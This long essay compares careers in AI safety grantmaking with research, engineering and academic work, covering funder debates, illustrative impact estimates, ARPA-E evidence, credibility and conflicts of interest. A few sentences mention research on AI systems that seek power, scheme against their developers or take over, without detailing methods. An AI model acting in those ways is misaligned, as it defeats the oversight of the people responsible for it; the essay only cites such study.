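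AI safety grantmaking has sometimes been short of money rather than people. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a 2023 post, relayed reports that funders who had long had more money than good projects were suddenly short of money. When funding is scarce, a new grantmaker mostly moves money from one decent project to another.

### Theorem, MATS and Timaeus

Grantmakers can also influence what people propose. About a year before Mendel wrote his post, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for the computing in one experiment. Mendel spoke to him several times and encouraged him to plan something more ambitious. Their conversations, which also involved Rajashree Agrawal, led to a $1 million grant to found a project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should.

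Gross and Agrawal started Theorem, the first company of its kind to get into the start-up programme Y Combinator. The company then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. Both founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

The story is a good counterexample to the claim that grantmakers merely choose among existing projects, because a person who only sorted applications would have said yes or no to $10,000. It is weaker evidence of how much Theorem reduces the risk from AI. Investors value a company for its expected profits, and Mendel describes himself as only "reasonably excited" about this kind of work.

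An earlier grant helped to start MATS. According to Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project by students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

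Berger chose this example because it turned out well, and it does not show how many similar grants achieved nothing. It also dates from 2019, when AI safety attracted little money, so a small project that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other places to seek funding. A promising project today has more. Julian Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and advises anyone considering the job to ask grantmakers privately. He may well be right about them, but outsiders can judge the job only by the few successes that have been made public.

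Sometimes a grant mainly brings forward work that would have found money later. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) reviews grants from Manifund, which gives selected experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute. In late 2023, four of these experts gave $143,200 to a team exploring a new approach to interpretability. The team later founded the research group Timaeus and received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks the team would probably have got the later money anyway, but that the early grants got Timaeus started several months sooner. Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland believes that Manifund's public backing also helped persuade the later funders.

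### The argument between Muehlhauser and Alexander

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient routinely hired fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds, and had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

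The blogger Scott Alexander replied four days later that he could not see why the money had to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes on temporary grantmakers who know the field, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two, then give millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

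He also complained about the hiring. He had earlier asked Hazell why funders could not employ some of the many bright young people who wanted to help, and understood from the answer that funders needed people with six or more years of experience. If so, he said, the adverts should make this clear. Otherwise thousands of very clever people would put a lot of effort into applying and all get rejected. He had largely stopped urging his friends to apply.

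Muehlhauser did not fully agree with Hazell. He said that senior and specialist posts need years of experience, but that his team had hired four generalists straight from university or around the time of graduate school. All four had moved a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. A shortage of experienced managers limited how many more he could hire. Hazell replied that he had meant only that senior people were scarcer and that being bright was not enough, not that grantmakers must be senior.

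As for the money, Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need more:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than money from Coefficient.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient cannot investigate every grantee again every few months.
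- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a larger grant, and nobody has time to do so soon.

Another grantmaker could shorten the queue and review past grantees more often. But extra staff at Coefficient would do little for an organisation that wants other funders, and Coefficient is choosing to hold some money back for better opportunities. Muehlhauser did not say how much of the gap each reason explained, so we can't tell from his answer how much money one more hire would release. He also didn't explain why Coefficient could not quickly give more to grantees it already trusts. If a year's delay is very harmful, topping up those grants with slightly less care might be better than leaving the money unspent.

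A commenter suggested that Coefficient could investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring. Hazell replied in late June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already asking for less rigour than a year earlier.

Muehlhauser said that, as far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made almost all its grants to people who applied. New hires, at least on his own team, would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for projects that did not exist yet, he said. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the case for another grantmaker depend on how well this active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser said his teams had had strong success with it but gave no success rate. Aaron Scher, another commenter, wrote in July that he had not seen evidence to justify confidence in it. Someone replied with several examples of organisations that funders had helped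 to create, but agreed that the overall picture was confused.

Marcus Abramovitch, one of the four experts who had backed Timaeus, doubted that the field was short of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of roughly 50 grantmakers, which is about three organisations of ten people each. Many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and needed no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that a better comparison was with the number of people who could work in the field if someone paid them. Abramovitch was not convinced, and said that if there is plenty of money and too few good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves instead.

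The hiring standards became a little clearer in June, when a rejected applicant posted Coefficient's email under Muehlhauser's post. According to the email, more than 1,500 people had applied, and those who stood out already knew AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, had proposed strong projects and had done well in a short assignment. In September another reader, Jenna Parr, wrote that the recent graduates Muehlhauser had mentioned all went to Harvard or Oxford.

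Four people are too few to show that Coefficient chooses by university. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it put a lot of weight on anonymised tests and that only a minority of its hires came through referrals or active networking. But Parr's point matters to graduates of other universities, because Muehlhauser had offered the four as evidence that inexperienced people could do the job and had not said what set them apart. The exchange also shows that an applicant's chances can be poor even if the few who get offers are very hard to replace.

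### A worked estimate

Even a small additional effect can be worth a lot when one person directs so much money. Suppose a new grantmaker directs $30 million in a year, the lower of Muehlhauser's figures, and that it costs $200,000 to employ one person for a year, including overheads. The grants then pay for 150 person-years of work:

$30,000,000 ÷ $200,000 = 150

Suppose also that the grantmaker could have spent the year on research as valuable as the average year of funded work. The two jobs do equal good if 1/150 of the value of the funded work, or about 0.7%, would not have existed without this grantmaker. For a researcher ten times as productive as the average grantee, that share rises to about 7%.

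These percentages are harder to beat than they look, because unspent money is still available later. If the grants would otherwise have gone out a year late, the grantmaker has only made the work start a year sooner. The table starts with the assumption that a year's delay reduces the value of the work by 10%, then adds further assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Gain, in years of the grantmaker's own research |
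|---|---|
| None of the work would otherwise happen | 150 |
| All of it would happen a year later and be worth 10% less | 15 |
| Colleagues would have made half the grants on time | 7.5 |
| A funded year is worth a fifth of a year of the grantmaker's own research | 1.5 |
| 1% of the money pays for work as harmful as the grantmaker's research is useful | 0 |

All the percentages are illustrative. If a year's delay would halve the value of the work, the gain would be six years instead of zero. Grantmaking still looks better than research under many plausible assumptions, but the advantage is much smaller than 150 to one and can disappear when several things go wrong at once.

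In the last row, only $300,000 of harmful grants would cancel the remaining gain, because the table counts the harm in full, as if nobody else would have funded that work. One commenter under Muehlhauser's post thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Whether or not the commenter is right, a single large mistake could outweigh many modest successes. This risk is also a reason to hire more grantmakers, if they have time to spot a harmful project that a rushed colleague would have approved.

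### What donors and senior staff can stop

A grantmaker can't spend $30 million however they like. Muehlhauser said in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that these limits were unclear and might change, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He also thought a lack of promising opportunities held this work back more than a lack of money.

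Money can be scarcer for lobbying. When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress, it wrote in an email that such organisations had to meet an "especially high bar". This was partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment, so they have fewer potential donors. A new grantmaker who wants to support lobbying may therefore have to find a donor as well as a good project.

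Grantmakers also have to persuade their senior colleagues. Hazell says a grant can seem obvious to someone who has spent months on a subject but not to a chief executive with many other responsibilities. Grantmakers can therefore make a difference by arguing well for a good project, but they can also lose the argument. Hiring more junior staff gives busy senior people more cases to read, unless they delegate more decisions.

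### Experience and formal criteria

The former head of the Center for AI Policy published a long critique of AI safety funders in June 2025. Several of them had refused to fund the organisation, which had run out of money and shut down. The critic looked up the AI grantmaking staff of five funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Few had much experience in political advocacy either.

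The critic also complained that funders relied on personal judgement. In an earlier job, the critic spent five years helping to run grant rounds for homelessness services, where applicants could earn a set number of points for each result, such as up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Open Philanthropy's published criteria for AI governance grants include track record and cost-effectiveness, but its staff weigh them "holistically", and its rejection email contained no scores. The critic argued that without a scoring system, grantmakers who come from research can drift towards funding researchers without noticing. The critic would let grantmakers overrule a score if they wrote down why.

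One AI governance grantmaker, who had also started young, defended the hiring. The grantmaker argued that moving an experienced AI safety specialist into grantmaking usually takes that person away from other important work. Experienced people from outside the field have not always done well in the role, because experience doesn't guarantee that someone cares about the cause or takes initiative. The grantmaker also thought that people learn less from advocacy than one might expect, because they seldom find out which of their actions worked.

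If advocates learn so little from their results, grantmakers who judge advocacy from further away will probably learn even less. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient benefits from having made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and from private information about how they turned out, but outsiders cannot check what it learned. One grantmaker feared that scoring would lead applicants to chase points, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critic replied that a funder could score the quality of the meetings too.

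Research on ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds risky energy technology, offers some evidence about scores and personal judgement. According to the National Academies, its programme directors serve renewable three-year terms and have "significant discretion in recommending projects". Outside experts score the proposals, but a programme director can recommend one with a low score. The head of the agency formally makes the decision and nearly always follows the programme director's recommendation.

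*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals submitted to the agency between 2009 and 2015. About half of the funded projects would not have been funded if the agency had simply chosen the highest-scoring proposals. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed. They favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and did not seem put off by a low rating from another. Among 165 completed projects, those that directors had chosen despite low scores did about as well as the others on publications, patents and early commercial progress.

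The person in charge clearly affected which projects got money. But equal results do not show that the directors were especially good at predicting which projects would succeed, since the same pattern could appear if neither they nor the reviewers could do so. The study had no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, and a few years of patents and papers may not capture the breakthroughs the agency wants. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The findings still weaken the case for following scores mechanically, but they are compatible with the critic's actual proposal, because ARPA-E's directors saw written scores before deciding whether to override them.

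There is better evidence that funders can change what people work on. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won energy grants with similar scientists outside the programmes. After the grant, the winners' research moved closer to the grant's topic, most of all at ARPA-E. General calls for proposals shifted research less. This supports using narrow calls in AI safety, though it does not show that the funder chose a better topic than the scientists would have.

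ARPA-E's overall record also looks good. According to the climate news site Grist, a National Academies study requested by Congress found that the agency's $4 billion had led to more than $20 billion of further funding. Its projects were also much more likely to get patents and investment than those it had refused. The refused projects may have been weaker to begin with, so the grants probably explain only part of the difference. AI safety funders would struggle to make even this comparison, because nobody can count the disasters that a grant prevented.

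### How outside research reaches AI companies

Much of the work that grantmakers fund happens outside AI companies, so it affects the companies' models only if someone acts on it. In the 2023 session, a new recruit asked whether this made Open Philanthropy's grants less important. The reply was that companies cannot hire everyone who could do useful research, so paying outsiders increases the total amount of research, and that outsiders' ideas reach companies in several ways.

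Besides the spread of papers and the hiring of academics, the staff expected outsiders to do more work on large models using access that companies sell or provide. They also expected to fund more organisations that work directly with AI companies, such as specialists who look for ways to make a model misbehave. METR's 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents is an example of how closely outsiders can work with an AI company.

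Research can also influence companies through governments and public opinion. One estimate from the 2023 session was that well over half the value of the technical projects Open Philanthropy funded that year would come from evidence of dangerous abilities and from showing that ordinary training can produce misaligned models. Such evidence can affect every company at once if regulators or the public respond to it, but a company can ignore an outside paper more easily than its own failed safety test.

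Company staff can build a safeguard straight into a product, but mostly at one employer, which can overrule them. A grantmaker can support work aimed at several companies and governments, but each project has to succeed, and the grantees then have to persuade someone to use the results.

Grantmaking therefore compares less well with a good safety engineering job than with research. Suppose only one in 20 of the 150 funded person-years changes what a company or government does, which leaves 7.5. If the grants would have gone out a year later without the extra grantmaker, and the delay would have lost 10% of their value, the grantmaker adds only 0.75 person-years. An engineer who spent the year building an equally useful safeguard that reached users would have added slightly more, one person-year, provided nobody else at the company would have built it.

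## Public credibility and visible output

Outside researchers who want a company or government to act on their findings need people there to believe them. In a 2023 question to Open Philanthropy, Max Nadeau assumed that papers, degrees and prestigious job titles earn this trust. Ajeya Cotra replied that her job at a funder had probably made her better known than a university career would have. But someone respected throughout AI safety may still have no credibility with a senator. Work that strangers can inspect, a good reputation inside the field, and standing with journalists, officials and the public are different things, and most jobs do not offer all three.

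In typical cases, the jobs compare roughly like this:

| Job | Work that strangers can inspect | Reputation inside AI safety | Standing with the public and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmaker | Short grant notices, calls for proposals, some blog posts | Often high, but hard to separate from control of money | Low, except for the funder's leaders |
| Researcher at a funder | Long reports under the author's own name | High if the reports are good | Some, through talks and interviews |
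| Programme role | Records of where past participants work | Good among mentors, employers and alumni | Low, except for founders |
| PhD student or professor | Papers, a thesis, published code | Varies with the topic | High for professors, lower for students |
| Company engineer | Products and some papers, though much is secret | High among colleagues who see the work | High interest, mixed with suspicion |

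### Papers, products and alumni

Academic papers are the easiest work to inspect because readers can see who wrote them, check the method and try to repeat the experiment. A company engineer's work may reach far more people, but few users know who wrote the code. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who move to industry also publish much less.

Programme staff can point to their alumni's careers as evidence of their work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and places them for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. That record is impressive, though applicants probably want such a career already. Credit for it also goes more to the institute than to any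 employee. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* profiles Horizon and its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, but a junior manager who chose excellent fellows is unlikely to get similar attention.

### Why grant work is hard to see

The public record of a grant is often a short notice. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, for example, describes a grant of $2,869,940, awarded in January 2022 to train people in AI or biosecurity policy and place them in jobs. It credits the recommendation to Open Philanthropy as a whole. Readers can't tell from it how well a particular grantmaker investigated the fellowship or what the alternatives were.

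Much of the detail of a grantmaker's work has to stay private. Former colleagues speak frankly about an applicant because they trust the grantmaker not to repeat it. According to 80,000 Hours, some grants are too sensitive to discuss, and grantmakers do some research they can't publish. They write many of their best arguments in confidential memos for colleagues, which they usually can't show to a future employer the way a researcher can show a paper.

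The recipient of a successful grant gets most of the credit. 80,000 Hours names the scenario *AI 2027* and METR's graph of the length of tasks AI models can complete as well-known products of philanthropic funding. Readers associate both with the people who made them. When Redwood Research helped investigate OpenAI's agents, Stan's headline was about the non-profit and its grant, and most readers would never think about the work of whoever had argued for that grant inside Coefficient.

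Achievements in other areas of philanthropy can also go largely unnoticed. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes an early project at Open Philanthropy to estimate what its grants for cage-free egg campaigns had achieved. The numbers astonished him because they suggested that the organisation had helped bring about an enormous moral achievement that most of the world had not noticed.

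Julian Hazell says one drawback of grantmaking is that a grantmaker's wider circle of peers will not necessarily know about a great grant, whereas research gives them something to evaluate and credit. A grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that much of the good done in the job earns no social credit.

Grantmakers gain a different kind of standing, because people in the field care what they think. Hazell says they get some status as important judges of taste. They also get time with senior researchers and policy experts who would otherwise be hard to reach, a benefit Catherine Brewer told 80,000 Hours she had underrated before joining.

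This standing is hard to measure, even for the grantmaker who has it. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that praise and respect can be hard to believe when they may come from "your position of power." Applicants have a reason to flatter grantmakers, who may learn which praise was sincere only after leaving the job. Hazell's move from Coefficient to become head of AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation is mildly encouraging. But Astralis is another funder in the same field, so the move does not show that his reputation would have helped him elsewhere.

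Even close observers can misjudge grantmaking. Luke Muehlhauser complained in lukeprog's quick takes that people in communities close to AI safety increasingly misunderstood what his part of Open Philanthropy funded and why. This kind of misunderstanding makes it hard for outsiders to judge individual grantmakers.

Some of this secrecy is optional. Effective Altruism Funds, a group of smaller funds, publishes reports on its decisions, and Brewer, Hazell and Jake Mendel have written publicly about the job. A candidate who cares about visible output should ask a funder how much its staff may publish and whether they can do so during working hours.

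### Open Philanthropy's published research

Cotra was not the only person to build a reputation by publishing research at the funder. Carlsmith joined full-time in early 2019 and later led its Worldview Investigations team, which studied the beliefs behind the organisation's priorities. An early summary of what the team was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Carlsmith lists reports on each part:

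- On when powerful AI might arrive, Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would need. Carlsmith estimated how much computation the human brain does, and Tom Davidson wrote a separate forecast.
- On how fast AI would improve once it was close to human ability, known as take-off speed, Davidson built a model based on computing power.
- On the economy, Davidson examined whether AI could cause explosive growth. David Roodman, who worked outside the team, modelled the long-run path of world output.
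- On catastrophe, Carlsmith wrote about AI systems that seek power or secretly scheme against their developers, while Cotra wrote about AI takeover.

The team published this work so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers could follow its reasoning, and then either agree or show where it had gone wrong. It followed the example of GiveWell's public analyses of charities that hand out bed nets against malaria. The team knew that most people would not read the reports closely, but thought outsiders could learn something even from a spot check. People who distrust a grant decision can rarely check the reasoning behind it in this way.

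Carlsmith also supports Cotra's comparison with academia. As a graduate student he had hoped for a career in philosophy, and he thought Open Philanthropy had given him an even better version of it, with fewer academic constraints and more room for the subjects he cared about most. It also tolerated the time he spent on his own essays. In September 2025 he spoke at the University of Texas at Austin in a new series on AI and human objectives (Carlsmith, 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*). One invitation is weak evidence of academic standing, but it shows that a philosopher at a funder could get a university audience without a faculty post.

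Both witnesses were mainly researchers. The best-known people whose main job was making grants have usually had another source of recognition. Muehlhauser leads a large programme and earlier wrote a long report on consciousness and which beings matter morally. Alexander Berger gives interviews, including the one to Smith, because he runs the organisation. People in the field read the public posts of Brewer, Hazell and Mendel, many of which are about grantmaking.

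There is little evidence that grantmaking alone makes someone widely known. A fair test would be to follow people hired into research and grantmaking at the same time, and compare how often researchers cite them, journalists quote them and officials ask for their advice.

The reports gave their authors a reputation they could take elsewhere. Davidson went to the research group Forethought in early 2025. Lukas Finnveden, who had worked with him on how AI could help people seize power, left for Redwood Research that summer. Carlsmith later moved to Anthropic and Cotra to METR.

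### References and publications

AI safety employers told MATS Research that they trust a respected colleague's recommendation even more than publications. One reason may be that a paper does not show how much help its author needed.

A recommendation has to come from someone whose standards the employer knows. Interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant." They wanted established safety researchers to assess a person's judgement, speed, communication and independence in a standard form. A PhD student with several good papers may therefore be at a disadvantage against a MATS fellow whose mentor the employer knows.

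A reference from a manager who has read a grantmaker's private memos partly makes up for the lack of publicly visible work. Grantees are less useful as referees because many hope for another grant, so even sincere praise may look self-interested.

The finding applies mainly to technical safety organisations. Faculty committees also read references, but a private recommendation will not replace the published research they expect. Journalists need to explain to readers why someone is worth quoting, which is easier with a professor or a former OpenAI employee than with someone other grantmakers admire.

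Government is different again, because a congressional office that has never heard of a leading safety researcher would still understand a candidate's formal background. People MATS Research interviewed about governance jobs said that candidates most often lacked a combination of policy understanding and direct government experience, though there were fewer of these interviews. Open Philanthropy introduced the 15 people in its first policy fellowship by their formal backgrounds. One had been a programme officer at the National Academies and was studying part-time for a doctorate at Johns Hopkins.

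Relying on trusted colleagues helps small organisations hire people they can depend on, but it can make the field look to outsiders like a circle of friends who employ and fund each other. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff have close ties to groups that benefit from its grants, and that these ties give staff useful knowledge but can also create real or apparent conflicts.

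### When the funder becomes the story

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow in their office, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The arrangement was legal, but critics called it a conflict of interest and feared that a focus on distant risks would draw Congress away from rules that would restrain AI companies sooner.

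Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several new AI policy groups were linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many people in AI safety belong to the movement or have ties to it. Someone at one of these groups could write a careful policy paper and still have to begin a meeting by explaining who paid for it.

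Responding to the criticism, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. That is a reasonable defence of the fellowship Horizon ran, but it is less reassuring about the earlier one, which Open Philanthropy ran under its own name and which did train and place people. It also doesn't settle whether fellows would feel free to disagree with the source of their salaries. Horizon got $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

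The attacks on effective altruism became much harsher in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that one of its under secretaries called the ideology dangerous. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey, which makes the movement easy for a Republican administration to attack. Stan reported that Berger has conceded the movement's name has baggage while defending its goal. A grantmaker who hopes to advise Republican officials later may now find their employer's name an obstacle.

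The accusations also reach people who have never worked for a funder. Bass (2026), a blogger, claimed that METR could not judge Anthropic independently because Good Ventures held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and paid for much of the network around METR. If that is right, METR's supporters gain when Anthropic does well. That is relevant, but it does not support Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The couple behind Good Ventures no longer profit personally from the stake, according to their spokesperson, but a charity can still have more to give away when the shares rise.

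In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a stronger criticism that does not depend on tracing money. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but they still exist. People who leave a funder or an AI company to become independent evaluators, as Cotra and Joe Benton did, will face the same questions about their independence.

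Some critics of AI safety also have interests at stake. Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine surged just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though others had no known connection. The surge alone doesn't show coordination, since everyone was reacting to the same news. Johnston also accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism.

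Similar caution applies to a student newspaper's investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleges that effective altruists used political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for slowing AI down. Shared funding and shared aims are normal in political campaigns, and they don't show whether the campaigners are right about the danger.

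The attacks have not obviously made the public less worried about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But people can share a funder's concern without trusting its staff, and officials may avoid meeting them if it would look bad in the press.

Coefficient described its growing work with other donors in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* This work may not help its grantees' credibility much, because if many of those donors work at Anthropic, it will be harder to convince sceptics that the grantees are independent of the company.

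### Company staff and their shares

The public pays more attention to company employees than to grantmakers, but may doubt their motives. The investor Michael Burry called AI companies' proposals for a slowdown self-serving, as reported by 梦瑶 (2026) in *A社“AI末日”资本黑手被揪出，炒作焦虑为IPO圈钱！难怪仇视DeepSeek开源*. He argued that a slowdown would benefit the companies already in the lead, and that describing a product as dangerously powerful is good publicity before a stock-market listing.

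In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argued that experts with nothing to gain from AI companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but the survey is still good evidence that the concern did not begin as a sales pitch. Professors are useful in this argument because they can give the same warning without owning shares in the companies, though this advantage is smaller for a professor whose research group depends on funding from Coefficient.

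Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith expected people to receive and scrutinise his views on AI differently once he worked there, and thought this could discourage him from speaking at all. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and could cope if the company's shares lost value. He also pointed out that people outside AI companies often own AI stocks, though he accepted that an employee with a say in safety decisions can affect the share price much more directly.

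Working at a company can also make a warning more believable. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's technical judgements about the risk are unusually credible because it is an industry leader, and so it should choose carefully when to raise the alarm. Coxon's resignation shows how widely an employee's warning can spread. His posts had 173 million views by late September, according to Johnston, and he had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested.

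That sacrifice did not protect him from criticism. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepted that his fear seemed heartfelt but described him as a long-standing believer in AI doom whose network had helped him stage a media event. An employee can look like an activist for giving up shares that some critics would have called him greedy for keeping. A professor with no company shares and no grant from a safety funder is harder to dismiss for either reason, though few professors have seen what Coxon saw.

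## Career development and the cost of making one's own path

People who leave a job take their skills, savings and reputation with them. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks grantmaking skills are more transferable than they may first appear, but 80,000 Hours warns that a grantmaker's career capital may have little value outside AI safety.

### What each job teaches

Ajeya Cotra said that making grants had taught her to refuse people, give harsh feedback and handle differences in power. Brewer adds that grantmakers watch many organisations succeed and fail, often for unexpected reasons, and have to work out why. Alex Lawsen, another Coefficient grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours that a grantmaker could see inside ten organisations at once, compared with the one a board member might see. Grantmakers also learn to pick up new subjects quickly. Julian Hazell has had to take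 crash courses in American tort law, hiring problems in the European Union, and how AI companies monitor the models their customers are using.

Brewer and 80,000 Hours disagree less than they seem to, because 80,000 Hours mainly worries that grantmakers have little work to show employers. Its profile recommends experience in venture capital, management or recruiting as preparation for grantmaking, which suggests that grantmaking skills would be useful in those jobs too. Brewer concedes that AI safety grantmaking is so new that nobody can be sure what options a person has after a couple of years in the job.

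Grantmakers are most likely to lose their technical skills. Cotra said in 2023 that the job requires a good grasp of existing research, but reading about experiments doesn't maintain the skill of running them. Someone who spent three years making grants would probably need months of practice before they were useful in a research team again.

Engineering skills transfer most easily, since any software company can use them and test them in an interview. A PhD teaches narrower skills, but universities, companies and governments all recognise the degree. Programme staff learn to recruit, organise and manage, which many employers need. Cameron Holmes moved from finance to MATS and then to the AI Security Institute, which shows that these skills can at least get a person into AI safety and from one employer to another within it.

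### Where former grantmakers went

Luke Muehlhauser reports that Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson left Open Philanthropy for more direct work, but this does not show whether either of them disliked making grants. Dewey became a grantee of Open Philanthropy (2022), which recommended $175,000 for him to continue a website about the global risk from AI and to propose safety experiments. Another grant of the same size paid for him to summarise existing research for newcomers to the field. Having a former employer that will fund independent work is an advantage, but these grants are poor evidence of how someone who did not know Dewey would have valued his grantmaking experience.

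Olsson had good alternatives before she made any grants. Collins (2020), in *Catherine Olsson ’08*, describes her as a research software engineer who had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, so technical work was a return to an earlier career for her.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated one of Dewey's grants, has had the most varied career of the group. He had a PhD in philosophy and had been a researcher at Oxford before he worked at Open Philanthropy. He later ran the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and led policy work at the Center for AI Safety. He now runs the Secure AI Project, which he co-founded to develop and promote AI policy.

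Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and ran it for years. By October 2023 its AI teams no longer reported to him and he no longer approved grants. He then became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. He said he was leaving because people might still think he controlled funding, and because he wanted to get away from the power that comes with controlling it. His marriage to the president of a major AI company added to the confusion about his role. He also wanted to discuss AI with people outside his usual network.

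Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. According to the Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, he had written about the principles behind such voluntary commitments while at Carnegie, so both jobs continued the same line of work. His move to Carnegie is the clearest example of someone leaving a funder for an established institution outside AI safety, but he had run a large foundation, which few grantmakers have done.

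Hazell's experience is a better guide for someone starting out. He joined Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after graduate school because he wanted a job in AI safety, this was the only one available to him, and his savings were running out. Two and a half years later he left for another funder, the Astralis Foundation. He gave no reason for leaving and still recommended Coefficient to others.

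Five careers like these can't show what usually happens. People seldom hear about a grantmaker who spends a year looking for work, whereas they do hear about one who joins Anthropic or founds an organisation. Most of the five also had impressive careers before or apart from their grantmaking. A useful study would follow everyone a funder hired in a given year, including those who stayed, and compare them with people who turned down offers. Coefficient could at least publish where its former staff work, as MATS does for its alumni.

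The stories of people who stayed have the opposite bias. Open Philanthropy (2025) published nine such stories in a post that also encouraged readers to look at its vacancies. After the first year of an economics PhD at MIT, Hazel Browne interned at Open Philanthropy and then accepted a full-time research job there. Browne planned to return to academia after a few years but decided to stay because colleagues worked together far more than PhD students do. Only one of the nine people was a grantmaker, and that person worked on global health.

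### Cotra's later career

Cotra praised her career at Open Philanthropy in October 2023, when the hardest part of it was just beginning. She had started making grants after FTX collapsed in late 2022, which left hundreds of people without money its foundation had promised them. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals, and she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She took charge of the technical safety programme the following year, after everyone who had worked on it left.

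Karnofsky, her manager, stepped away at about the same time. She was used to arguing with him about the substance of her work, but the remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. She told 80,000 Hours that she wrote a long memo proposing that the funder develop its own view of each line of research, and hoped the leaders would argue with her about it. They were somewhat sceptical but let her go ahead, which left her feeling alone with the plan.

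She tried to build a team around the idea, but it was too vague to hire for easily. She also found it hard to delegate, and suspects she might have got through the grants for AI benchmarks faster alone. In September 2024, after eight years of full-time work, she took four months off.

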